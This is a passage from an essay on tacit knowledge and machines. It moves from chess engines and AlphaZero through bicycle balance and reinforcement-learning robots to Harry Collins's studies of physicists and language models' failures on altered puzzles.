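Some details of this theory turned out to be wrong. *Five Seconds or Sixty?* reports that masters can recall several boards in a row, and that giving them another task in between does little harm, which would be surprising if they held everything in short-term memory. *Expert Chess Memory* repeated the timing experiment and found the same two-second pauses, but its masters used much larger chunks than the single master in the 1973 study. Strong players also have a small advantage on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar groups appear by chance.

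Dreyfus and Simon agreed that masters don't win by searching more, but they disagreed about what masters do instead. Dreyfus thought an expert responds to the whole situation without breaking it into parts. Simon thought a program could store the parts, each with a move to consider. The pauses support Simon's view, because the master rebuilt the board a group at a time. The larger chunks in the later study bring the two views closer. But these experiments tested memory for positions, so they couldn't settle how masters find good moves. Simon's theory was also hard to turn into a program, because no master could list 50,000 patterns.

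### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

In 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It looked several moves ahead, examining about 200 million positions a second, and used a formula to score the positions it reached. It then worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose its best move. Its engineers chose what the formula should count, such as the safety of the king, and tuned it with help from grandmasters.

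Deep Blue showed that counting out could beat the best human player, which Dreyfus had given people little reason to expect. But its win did not refute his point about intuition. A person who considers fewer than 100 positions must be choosing them well, and Deep Blue did not need that ability because it examined millions.

AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind announced in 2017, came much closer to zeroing in. Its developers gave it the rules of chess but no human games or advice about strategy. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. AlphaZero then searches ahead, mostly along the moves with high probabilities, and uses the estimates to judge the positions it reaches.

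AlphaZero learned by playing millions of games against itself, starting with almost random moves. The training program adjusted the network's weights to bring its move probabilities closer to those produced by the search, and its estimates closer to the results of the games. As the network improved, so did the search, which then produced better examples for training the network. AlphaZero later beat Stockfish, then the leading conventional program, while examining about a thousandth as many positions a second.

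In Dreyfus's terms, the network zeroes in and the search counts out. The network learned to zero in without anyone stating a rule or any master listing patterns. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the network's activations. According to The Decoder, the network learned piece values first and then, quite suddenly, the basics of openings. The Dreyfus brothers' novice also starts with piece values, but learns them from an instructor.

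### Choosing a move without looking ahead

AlphaZero still searched when it played, so its results don't show how good the network's judgement was on its own. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) trained a network to play without search.

The researchers took 10 million games people had played on the website Lichess. For every legal move in every position, Stockfish spent a twentieth of a second estimating the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken about 24 years to compute one after another. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict each estimate from the position and the move alone. To play, the network rates every legal move and picks the highest-rated one, without considering how the opponent might reply.

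In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached an Elo rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It also found the complete solution to 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles. It can't have done this from memory, since only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions were in its training data.

Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament between programs. It included AlphaZero and its open-source successor, Leela Chess Zero, with and without their search. (These ratings are not comparable with the ones from games against people.)

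| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2299 | – |
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish, as used for the training data | – | 2711 |

Search raised the Elo ratings of AlphaZero and Leela by more than 400 points each. With that lead, either program should score over 90 percent against its own network playing without search.

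The Ruoss network was also much weaker against other programs on Lichess than against people, with a rating of 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, that the ratings of people and programs may not be comparable, and that people resign lost games while programs play on. Playing on helped the programs because the network was bad at finishing games. Its training data gave every forced win a score of 100 percent, so it could switch back and forth between a win in three moves and a win in five without completing either. The researchers had to let Stockfish choose the move in such positions, so the network did not play entirely without search.

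This network learned its judgement from Stockfish's counting out, and AlphaZero learned from its own searches, so Dreyfus could object that such judgement isn't intuition. But Chase and Simon gave much the same account of human masters, whose quick perception replaces reasoning they once did slowly. If a person's judgement counts as intuition despite the years of analysis behind it, it's hard to see why the network's shouldn't.

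Networks have since become stronger. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level using only its move probabilities. In one test, it won all five games against a player rated above 2100, although a grandmaster would also expect to do so.

The best programs still use both kinds of thinking. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, and even Stockfish now evaluates positions with a small neural network. The same researchers knew of no language model that had reached competition-level chess by reasoning in words. That fits Dreyfus's view that chess skill is more than a set of statements, but other neural networks have the skill, so it is not beyond machines.

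### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

A network that never learned from people may encode concepts that people lack. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a grandmaster-level transformer with 270 million weights. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may encode unfamiliar concepts, or familiar ones in a form the researchers' method couldn't detect.

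Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for unfamiliar ideas that people could learn. They started with a sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred and a worse one that it had considered. They then looked for a vector **v** that satisfied

**v** · **z⁺**ₜ ≥ **v** · **z⁻**ₜ at every step t

**z⁺**ₜ is the list of the network's activations at step t of the preferred sequence, and **z⁻**ₜ is the list at the same step of the worse one. The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. A vector that passes this test may represent something that AlphaZero's plan increases, such as room for its pieces. The researchers favoured vectors that were mostly zeros, to keep out irrelevant information.

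Most of these vectors were no use for teaching. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the finished version in positions illustrating the idea. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6 percent of the vectors. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the remainder, keeping only those they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human ones.

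Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on three or four ideas each, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

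In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where a black pawn could chase it away, then retreated to the same square. This seemingly wasteful detour lures the pawn forward and weakens the black king's defences, which allows White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not advanced.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had only four players. They also say the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped rule this out. Answers were also judged only by whether they matched AlphaZero's move, though in chess that is a good standard.

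Nobody told the players what the ideas were, and the researchers found the ideas hard to describe without oversimplifying. If the players did learn them, they learned from examples, as an apprentice does. Denning expects neural networks to form tacit knowledge that people can't read, but these results suggest that people can sometimes learn it.

### Expert judgement outside chess

AlphaZero could practise without limit because the rules of chess are fixed and every game has a definite result. According to Ruoss and colleagues, it trained on 44 million games. A person playing one game an hour, day and night, would need about 5,000 years to play that many.

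No program can simulate defendants as exactly as it can simulate a chessboard, and no engine like Stockfish can score a judge's bail decisions. If the judge keeps someone in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back for trial. Laws and local conditions also change, so old cases may be a poor guide to new ones. Schut and colleagues note that it is harder to check whether an idea is useful in science or medicine than in chess.

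People also have trouble learning when they don't see the results of their decisions. A judge who never learns which decisions were mistaken can become more confident over the years without getting better. Where results are missing, unlike in chess, we have less reason to trust either a machine's judgement or an expert's. People's advantage over machines is that they can become experts after thousands of cases rather than millions.

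In a 1988 essay, the Dreyfus brothers welcomed neural networks as an alternative to writing rules, but argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it treated the same situations as alike. They thought people's sense of similarity depended on having human needs and a human body. AlphaZero benefited from grouping chess positions in an unusual way, because the rules decide who wins. But people decide what counts as a good result in court, so a machine that groups cases in ways nobody else accepts may just be wrong.

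Dreyfus's most persistent objection was about relevance. In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, he used the example of betting on a horse race. A program could consider each horse's age, past results and jockey. But a horse's allergy to goldenrod, or a quarrel between its jockey and owner, might decide the race. Nobody could list every such fact in advance, and whether one matters depends on others, such as whether goldenrod grows near the track. In chess, by contrast, nearly everything that matters is visible on the board.

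This is a serious problem for a program that has to check facts one at a time, as Cyc's builders found. It's less serious for a trained network, because everything in its input can affect the output at once. A language model given a page of gossip from the stable along with the race card has a good chance of picking out the allergy, since it has learned from text how allergies affect animals.

But a program can take a horse's allergy into account only if the allergy is in the data it is given, whereas a good bettor at the racecourse might notice the horse sneezing without having been told to watch for it. The Ruoss network had the same problem on a small scale. A chess game is a draw if the same position comes up three times, but the researchers had given the network only the current position, so it could not detect that a draw was close. They noticed the problem and added a check.

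## Bodily skill: riding a bicycle and the state of robots

When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, one of IBM's team had to move the pieces for it. Small children can pick up a chess piece, but nobody can fully explain how they do it. Polanyi thought bodily skills like this were striking examples of tacit knowledge, and later writers best remember his example of riding a bicycle.

### The rule for staying upright

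In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi pointed out that cyclists keep their balance by steering into a fall. A rider who starts to tip left turns left, and the curve pushes the bicycle upright again. How sharply the rider must turn depends on the speed and the angle of lean.

Suppose a bicycle leans at an angle A while going round a steady curve of radius R at speed v. Its weight tends to tip it over further, with a turning effect of mgh sin A, where m is the mass of bicycle and rider, g is the strength of gravity, and h is the distance from the ground to the centre of mass, measured along the frame. The rider also feels an outward force of mv²/R, which tends to push the bicycle upright. The lean stays the same when the two effects are equal:

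mgh sin A = (mv²/R) × h cos A

The mass and height cancel out, leaving:

R = v² ÷ (g × tan A)

A cyclist leaning 5 degrees at 5 metres a second must follow a curve with a radius of about 29 metres (25 ÷ (9.81 × 0.0875)) to hold that lean. At 2.5 metres a second, the radius is about 7 metres. At either speed, a sharper curve brings the bicycle back up.

If the wheels touch the ground a metre apart, the front wheel must turn about 2 degrees at the higher speed and about 8 degrees at the lower one. At a slow walking pace of 1.25 metres a second, it must turn nearly 30 degrees, which is why slow cyclists wobble. Wertheim (2007), in *Bicycle stability in no-hands riding*, notes that steering into the lean works on almost any design, so people can ride many bicycles that look unrideable.

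### What cyclists get wrong

In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Polanyi wrote that he could cycle happily even if he had "an entirely wrong or grossly imperfect idea" of how he kept his balance. People are also vague about the bicycle itself. In *The science of cycology*, Lawson gave 81 people an unfinished sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame. Most of them rarely or never cycled, though nearly everyone in the study who rarely or never cycled had learned how. Forty-four percent of the drawings had at least one mistake that would have seriously impaired the bicycle. Many people drew the chain around both wheels, so it would have had to stretch whenever the rider steered.

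People did little better when they could choose from pictures. Keen cyclists rarely made these mistakes, so the task wasn't impossibly hard. But Lawson tested knowledge of how a bicycle works, and someone can balance on one without knowing where the chain goes.

Better evidence comes from a 1988 study by Doyle, which Gourlay describes in *Tacit knowledge*. The tracks of wet tyres show that riders start a fast turn by briefly steering the other way, known as counter-steering, although most riders believe they start by steering in the direction they want to go. To turn left, a rider has to lean left. Steering right for a moment moves the wheels out from underneath them so that they tip left, and they then steer into the lean.

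Counter-steering doesn't contradict Polanyi's rule, although Gourlay concludes that Polanyi was completely wrong about how cyclists balance. Counter-steering creates a lean, and the rule gives the curve that will maintain it.

Gourlay has a better argument against Polanyi's idea that cyclists follow the rule without knowing it: a marble rolling around a bowl obeys a precise equation without knowing any mathematics. The bicycle also does some of the steering itself. Åström, Klein and Lennartsson (2005), in *Bicycle Dynamics and Control*, explain that the front wheel touches the ground a few centimetres behind the line it pivots around, so when the bicycle leans, the ground turns the wheel into the lean. Above a certain speed, this can keep a bicycle upright with nobody on it. In their simple model, that speed is about 1.9 metres a second for a bicycle with a metre between its wheels and a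 fork tilted 20 degrees from vertical, though a real bicycle would need to go faster.

Åström and colleagues advise children learning to ride not to grip the handlebars too stiffly, so that the front fork can help stabilize the bicycle. This is explicit knowledge that helps beginners.

### Why knowing the rule isn't enough

Tsoukas (2002), in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, gives two reasons why nobody learns to ride a bicycle from the formula for R. A rule can guide a skilled action only once people have absorbed it so well that they no longer think about it, and the formula leaves out much of what a cyclist has to deal with. ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How* describes a bicycle on which turning the handlebars left points the wheel right. Anyone can understand that description, but an expert cyclist took eight months to learn to ride the bicycle.

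Collins thinks human brains and bodies are too slow to apply the rule. Åström and colleagues' model implies that if the centre of mass is a metre above the ground and nobody steers, a growing lean doubles about every 0.22 seconds. A study they cite found that motorcyclists applied force to the handlebars after a delay of about 0.1 seconds, which leaves little time to calculate a tangent.

Collins imagined cycling in weaker gravity, where a bicycle would fall more slowly. The Moon's gravity wouldn't help much, because the lean would still double about every half a second. For the lean to take ten seconds to double, gravity would have to be about 2,000 times weaker than on Earth. A cyclist there could read the rule for balancing off a card and follow it, provided the tyres still gripped.

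If Collins is right, the skill is no barrier in principle to a machine, because a computer can do the calculation in time. In Åström and colleagues' simplest model, a machine can keep a bicycle up by turning the front wheel in proportion to the lean. If the wheels are a metre apart, the machine must steer more than 0.4 degrees for each degree of lean at 5 metres a second, and more than 1.6 degrees at half that speed. In *Automatic bicycle balance assistance reduces probability of falling at low speeds* (2026), Haitjema, Alizadehsaravi and Moore disturbed people's handlebars and found that automatic control can also help human riders. So engineers have put the central part of Polanyi's example into a formula and built machines that use it.

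According to Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, Collins says that Polanyi "missed the full complexity of bike-riding", because riding in traffic takes collective tacit knowledge as well as balance. A cyclist at a junction has to judge whether a driver who has slowed down is giving way or looking for a house number. Neither weaker gravity nor a faster computer alone would make that judgement easier.

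### Learning to balance by falling over

Polanyi says people learn to ride a bicycle by "unconscious trial and error". He also describes an experiment by Ralph Hefferline and colleagues in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise by twitching a muscle so slightly that they didn't notice the movement.

Machines can learn by trial and error too, using a method called reinforcement learning. Bokser, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle*, used it to train a 23.5-kilogram robot bicycle. The robot has no rider, but it has a heavy upper body that it can throw around as a stunt cyclist would. It learned in a computer simulation, roughly as follows:

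1. A neural network receives readings such as which way is down, how fast the bicycle is rotating and how its joints are moving.
2. Fifty times a second, the network sets targets for the motors, such as a steering angle. Its weights start out random, so at first the robot falls over.
3. The training program scores each step. This score is called the reward.
4. If the robot breaks one of its operating limits, the attempt ends and it earns nothing more.
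5. A second network learns to predict how much reward will follow. The training program adjusts the first network's weights so that actions that turn out better than predicted become more likely.
6. After many attempts, the engineers copy the trained network to the real robot.

A simulation never matches the real world exactly. The training program therefore varies the physics and adds errors to the sensor readings, so that the network learns to cope with differences.

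For driving, the robot earns more reward the closer it gets to the speed and rate of turn it has been asked for. Fahmi, Ilvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning*, give several formulas for such rewards, including this one:

reward = exp(−(actual − target)² ÷ σ²)

The number σ sets how strict the reward is. Suppose the target speed is 3 metres a second and σ is 0.5. The robot earns a reward of 1 for exactly the right speed, 0.37 if it is off by 0.5 metres a second, and 0.02 if it is off by 1.

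Nobody has to program the network to steer into a fall, because a network that doesn't do so soon stops receiving rewards. The robot also learned a way to turn on the spot that its engineers hadn't planned. It throws its weight so that the front wheel moves sideways around the back wheel in small hops.

To teach the robot to jump, Fahmi and colleagues put it inside a ring-shaped obstacle in the simulation, with its goal outside. The ground was flat at first, and the ring got higher each time the robot reached the goal. Eventually the robot could get out only by jumping. When they kept the ring at one height, training failed.

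They then measured how often the physical robot succeeded.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Driving | 100% |
| Getting up, jumping on and off a table, flipping and lying down | 97% |
| Jumping on and off one table, 75 cm or 1 m high | 94% |
| Jumping onto a table while someone steers | 83% |
| Crossing two tables | 67% |
| Crossing three tables | 50% |

The robot had trained for the three-table course with only two obstacles, so it could partly adapt to something new. But Fahmi and colleagues say it still has trouble with tasks that require accurate wheel placement.

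The robot also had a lot of help. Cameras around the laboratory tracked its position, and for the jumps it had a map of the obstacles' heights. Its engineers trained separate networks for different stunts and wrote rules for switching between them. For the flip, they gave the training program a sequence of movements to imitate. Bokser and colleagues say that the robot can also work outdoors without the cameras, but the measured results come from the laboratory.

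### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to get computers to match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals' senses and movements had improved through evolution over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning was so recent that we aren't yet very good at it, which is why it feels difficult to us.

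In 2019, OpenAI trained neural networks to control a robot hand, made by the Shadow Robot Company, as it solved a Rubik's cube. An ordinary program could work out which faces to turn, and the hard part was turning them with one hand. The hand solved the cube in about 60 percent of trials with a moderate scramble and about 20 percent with the hardest.

The paradox gives the iceberg claim some support, since much of our brains' work seems to go into things we barely notice. It also fits Denning's view that tacit skills are harder for machines than explicit ones. But Moravec was explaining why some skills would take machines longer, and he expected robots as intelligent as people within about fifty years.

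The bicycle robot doesn't fit the paradox very well. Most people could never do a front flip on a bicycle, yet the robot does flips reliably. It moves on hard floors and has only a few rigid parts, which a simulation can copy fairly well. A kitchen has wet cloths, sticking drawers and bags that change shape when someone picks them up. People handle these things easily, but they are hard to simulate, and every kitchen is different.

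### Robots in unfamiliar kitchens

To deal with this variety, many developers now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" into robot movements. Developers usually start with a neural network trained on text and pictures. People then operate robots by remote control while computers record the camera images and the robots' movements. The network learns to predict what the operator would do next, much as a language model predicts the next word.

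Training on pictures and text seems to help robots handle unfamiliar things. In 2023, Google DeepMind's RT-2, which had such training, succeeded in about 62 percent of trials with objects, backgrounds or surroundings that its robot training hadn't included. An earlier model without the picture and text training succeeded in 32 percent.

In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested a robot running a model called π0.5 on chores such as clearing up dishes in homes it had never been in. Training in about 100 different places worked nearly as well as training in the test rooms. The robot still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and its own arm sometimes blocked its view of a spill it was meant to wipe up. It could also needlessly open and close the same drawer several times.

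Long chores were much harder. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a 2025 competition organised by researchers at Stanford, programs attempted 50 household tasks in simulated homes. The winning entry scored 26 percent, even with partial credit for unfinished tasks. A chore may involve dozens of steps. A robot that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake in only about 36 percent of attempts (0.95²⁰).

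Sport is a tougher test of speed. In 2024, a Google DeepMind robot played table tennis against 29 people. It beat all the beginners and 55 percent of the intermediate players, but lost every match against advanced ones. It had difficulty with very fast or low balls and with judging spin.

These results are from 2025 or earlier, and robots have probably improved since, so the results are better evidence of what machines can learn than of what they can't. Even so, the household robots were far less reliable than a person washing up in an unfamiliar kitchen.

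### A plate that starts to slip

People washing up depend on touch as well as sight. In experiments in the 1980s, Roland Johansson and Göran Westling found that people tighten their grip less than a tenth of a second after an object starts to slip, without having to think about it. With numbed fingers, people had trouble adjusting their grip to the object's surface. Few people could describe these adjustments, so knowing how to make them is tacit knowledge of the sort Denning has in mind.

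A machine can detect a slip. One kind of sensor has a soft gel fingertip with a small camera behind it. The camera records how the gel's surface stretches when something presses or slides against it, and a neural network can learn from these recordings of touch.

The bigger problem is that the internet contains a vast amount of text and video but very few recordings of touch. Different sensors also produce different kinds of data, and simulations are still poor at reproducing soft skin pressing on slippery objects. The robot hand that solved the Rubik's cube did it without a sense of touch, using cameras and position measurements. Robots may manage some jobs this way, but someone reaching into a full washing-up bowl can't see their fingers and has to rely on touch.

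### The robot violinist

Denning's virtuoso violinist also relies on touch and can't fully describe how to play. But some of what the violinist does can be explained, as cycling can. A string produces a clear, steady note only if the bow presses neither too lightly nor too hard, and the right range depends on the bow's speed and its distance from the bridge. The engineer John Schelleng worked out these limits in 1973. His formulas don't help a beginner in the middle of a note, just as Polanyi's rule doesn't help someone falling off a bicycle, but a robot could use them, or find the right pressure by trial and error.

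In 2007, Toyota showed a robot playing "Pomp and Circumstance" on the violin. The demonstration did not test whether the robot could play an unfamiliar piece or violin.

Reinforcement learning would also need a way to score the playing. A computer can easily measure whether a note is in tune, but not whether a pause before the last phrase is moving or sentimental. Listeners judge the pause partly by what they have heard before, and tastes change. So even if a robot mastered the bow, it might still lack the knowledge a violinist gains from belonging to a musical tradition.

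Denning may be right that a robot can't grasp how playing feels, which none of this addresses. But if he also thinks that this stops robots from playing beautifully, people can test that claim by holding auditions behind a screen, as many orchestras do. If experienced judges heard several unfamiliar pieces and consistently preferred people to robots, Denning would have evidence that the robots' playing lacked something, though they might lack practice rather than feeling. If the judges couldn't tell the difference, the robots would have the skill, but the test wouldn't show whether they felt anything.

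## Knowledge held by a community: laser builders and gravitational-wave physicists

Scientists learn much of their trade from colleagues, as violinists pick up a musical tradition from teachers and other players. Science is a good place to study this kind of learning because scientists write so much down. If people still need to spend time with a group before they can do its work, the group must know things that are not in its publications. Harry Collins has looked for such knowledge among physicists for more than fifty years, and he now uses his findings to argue that language models are less clever than they seem.

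### A laser that nobody could build from the instructions

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser, the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric pressure") laser. Many laboratories had been trying to make gas lasers more powerful by raising the gas pressure, but in dense gas the current tends to jump across in a single spark. The Canadian laboratory avoided this by using pulses too short for a spark to form. It kept the voltage manageable by sending the current across the laser instead of along it.

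Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the skill of building a TEA laser reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had one or were working on one, by asking each laboratory for the names of others. A questionnaire he sent to every physics department in the country turned up only three of the seven, and a search for papers citing the original articles turned up one.

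Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories learned from others that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or exchanges of staff. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from a go-between who knew all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

Secrecy was part of the reason. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article contains enough to prove you have done something, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". British universities were competing with each other, and some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

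The builders also left things out because they didn't know what mattered. One told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how his laser worked. Another laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One British group found such electrodes impossible to make, but another had a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American laboratory had one that used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

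Collins's best-known example concerns the capacitor, which is heavy, about the size of a car battery, and stores the charge for each pulse. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he explains that people working from a circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench and ran a lead up to the top electrode, and their lasers didn't work. People who had visited a successful laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, as they had seen others do, and their lasers could work.

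The difference was the inductance of the lead, which is its opposition to sudden changes in current. A longer lead has more inductance, and the laser needed a very sudden pulse. Returning to this story in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne say that a group could copy the frame without understanding inductance, though whoever first built one probably understood it. The role of inductance became widely known only later.

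The need to keep the lead short was relational tacit knowledge, which people could have stated but hadn't. Now that they have, a machine can use it as easily as a person can.

### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

Collins argues that science never runs out of tacit knowledge, because every new experiment goes through a stage that nobody fully understands. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, gives an example from the search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time. The planned detectors needed mirrors made of a material that keeps vibrating for a very long time once set ringing, a property physicists measure with a number called Q. For about twenty years a team in Moscow had reported Q values of up to 400 million for sapphire, but nobody in the West had measured more than about 50 million.

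To measure Q, the physicists hang a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread, make it vibrate, and time how long the vibration takes to die away. Friction in the thread or its clamp also absorbs energy, so a clumsy measurement gives too low a value. A group from Glasgow visited Moscow for a week in 1998 and then hosted one of the Russians, whom Collins calls Chekhov, in their own laboratory for another week, but they still failed. When Chekhov came back in June 1999, they finally measured a Q of over 100 million.

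They had learned from Chekhov to use a much shorter thread and to stop spending hours pumping out air before every trial. Above all, they said, they had learned patience. They used to accept a value if they got it several times in a morning, whereas Chekhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days. A published diagram had even shown the short thread, but readers could easily assume that the drawing wasn't to scale.

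Anyone can now read these lessons in Collins's paper, but by the time such lessons are published, physicists have moved on to experiments that require new, unpublished knowledge. A machine or person that learned only from publications would therefore always be somewhat behind the people in the laboratory. A machine that could run its own experiments might discover that a shorter thread works better, as somebody in Moscow must have done.

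### A paper that ten physicists ignored

Physicists also learn from each other what to ignore. In late 2010 a university physicist, whom Collins calls John Clapham, sent him a published paper arguing that the world's billion-dollar gravitational-wave detectors could never work. These detectors send laser beams down long tubes and measure tiny changes in the distance the light travels. Clapham argued that the effect would appear only if the light passed through some material, but the tubes contain a vacuum.

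In *Rejecting knowledge claims*, Collins describes emailing the paper to a dozen physicists who worked on the detectors. Ten replied. One called it "professionally done", with clear figures and equations that were mostly explained, but none intended to study it further. Eight had never heard of the journal, nine had never heard of the author, and none had come across the paper. Only one said he could reject it on purely technical grounds, because it contradicted calculations he had done years before.

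Collins drew up a list of eight reasons from their replies and his own knowledge of the field. The main ones were:

- Their training had taught them to read certain journals and not others.
- Something about the style seemed wrong. One physicist thought the abstract was "protesting too much".
- They had never heard of the journal or the author.
- The author had achieved little that they recognised.
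- The author and the journal mostly cited themselves and each other.
- Attacks on the theory of relativity were past their "sell-by date".

Collins had been studying these physicists since 1972, but he could have used only the last of these reasons himself. He hadn't heard of the journal either, but he couldn't infer anything from that because he didn't know which journals a physicist ought to have heard of. An experienced physicist from another field looked Clapham up online and saw "no obvious red flags".

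In Collins's terms, the reading habits and standards behind these reasons are collective tacit knowledge, which people acquire mainly by talking to other specialists. He thinks that outsiders who rely on reading can be badly mistaken. In 1999 the South African president, Thabo Mbeki, urged members of parliament to look online at the large literature on the dangers of AZT, a drug that reduces the risk of a mother passing HIV to her baby. Anyone who did could easily believe that scientists were still arguing about the drug, although specialists had almost no disagreement about giving it to pregnant women for a short time.

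The physicists were right about Clapham's paper. In 2015, detectors with vacuum tubes picked up gravitational waves. But the physicists may not have needed private conversations to reach their verdict. Some of them looked Clapham up on the web. The journal's own website complained about censorship by the scientific establishment. Clapham's 40 most recent papers on the preprint server most physicists use were all in a section they take less seriously. A language model can process all of this text, and it was probably trained on enough physics papers to identify the journals physicists usually cite. Collins himself suggests that experts could help outsiders judge better by explaining what they themselves look for.

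Joseph Weber's case is harder. In the 1960s he claimed to have detected gravitational waves with a fairly cheap apparatus, and other physicists eventually rejected the claim. He was well respected, though, and they answered two of his later unorthodox ideas, one of which threatened the funding of the big detectors. In 1996 they ignored another of his papers. An outsider would have to know a good deal about Weber's standing, and what was at stake each time, to predict which of his ideas other physicists would answer.

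### Why language models miss the conversation

Collins and Thorne apply this to language models. They argue that new scientific ideas start in conversation among small groups of people who trust each other. (They count emails and text messages as conversation if the people already know each other in person.) Models learn from writing, and at that stage hardly any has been published about the idea. A model might pick up some of the physicists' criteria from patterns in published text, but if it dismissed everything that rarely appears in published papers, it would also dismiss every new idea.

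Models do well once scientists have agreed on something and written it down. When Collins and Thorne asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, all of them answered no. Collins and Thorne conclude that models often seem to get cleverer because people have written more about a problem or because developers have corrected the answers by hand. They accept that better designs and training also help, but they don't see a growing general ability to reason. They write that the technology "is not going to exceed human understanding".

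Collins and Thorne concede that models could learn from speech. Someone could place a model among gravitational-wave physicists to pick up their way of thinking, as Collins did over 45 years, but like him, it would join the specialists without a general training in physics. They also think it would be dangerous for models to learn from speech in general, because nobody would control which of the world's conversations shaped a model, whereas scientists control who joins their discussions.

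That is a good reason for caution. But it means that models lack this knowledge because nobody has given them access to the community, whereas Denning's argument requires that the knowledge be impossible to encode.

### Monty Hall after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne's own experiment uses a puzzle named after the game-show host Monty Hall. One of three boxes contains a car and the other two each contain a goat. A contestant picks box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and offers the contestant box B instead. The contestant should switch, because box A still has its original one-in-three chance of containing the car, which leaves box B with a two-in-three chance.

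In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a "dumb" version of the Monty Hall problem in which the boxes had glass doors. ChatGPT still recommended switching, although the contestant could see where the car was. It later began to answer correctly. Collins and Thorne presume that it had learned from online discussion of Fraser's puzzle or that developers had intervened.

But Collins then made up a version in which the doors were opaque and the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled that perfectly too. Discussion of glass doors doesn't supply that answer. ChatGPT must at least have been able to move from one kind of clue to another, and Collins and Thorne admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

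They wanted a question that nobody had discussed, so in the last week of April 2025 they told 20 models that the survivors of an apocalypse were playing the game and asked whether the contestant should switch. All 20 answered yes. Claude mentioned that resources would be limited but wrote "the math remains the same".

Collins and Thorne also explained the original puzzle and its solution to a group of people and asked them the new question. They received 14 replies and discarded four, two because they gave no reasons and two because they argued with the standard solution. All ten of the others mentioned that a survivor might prefer a goat. It would provide milk and meat, while the car might have no petrol. A contestant who wants a goat should stick with box A, which has a two-in-three chance of containing one. (One person did even better and chose box C, where the goat was in plain view.)

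The difference is striking, but ten people is a very small sample, and half of the 20 models came from OpenAI or Google, so the models' answers weren't independent. The models' interpretation is also defensible, because puzzles often include a story that doesn't affect the answer. Most importantly, the models' training text surely included the facts that goats give milk and cars need petrol, so the models failed to use knowledge they already had from writing.

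Collins and Thorne call such failures "overshadowing", in which a model gives the familiar answer to a question that has been changed. Their examples come from Nikhil Anand, who told GPT-4o that someone had put a dead cat in a box with a radioactive isotope, and asked how likely the cat was to be alive a day later. GPT-4o said 50 percent, as if this were Schrödinger's thought experiment, in which the cat starts out alive. Anand also asked how a farmer could cross a river with one goat in a boat that had room for both. GPT-4o had the farmer going back and forth, as in the old puzzle with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage.

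Collins and Thorne accept that the apocalypse answers could be more of the same. People make this kind of mistake too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say two, even though they know the ark was Noah's.

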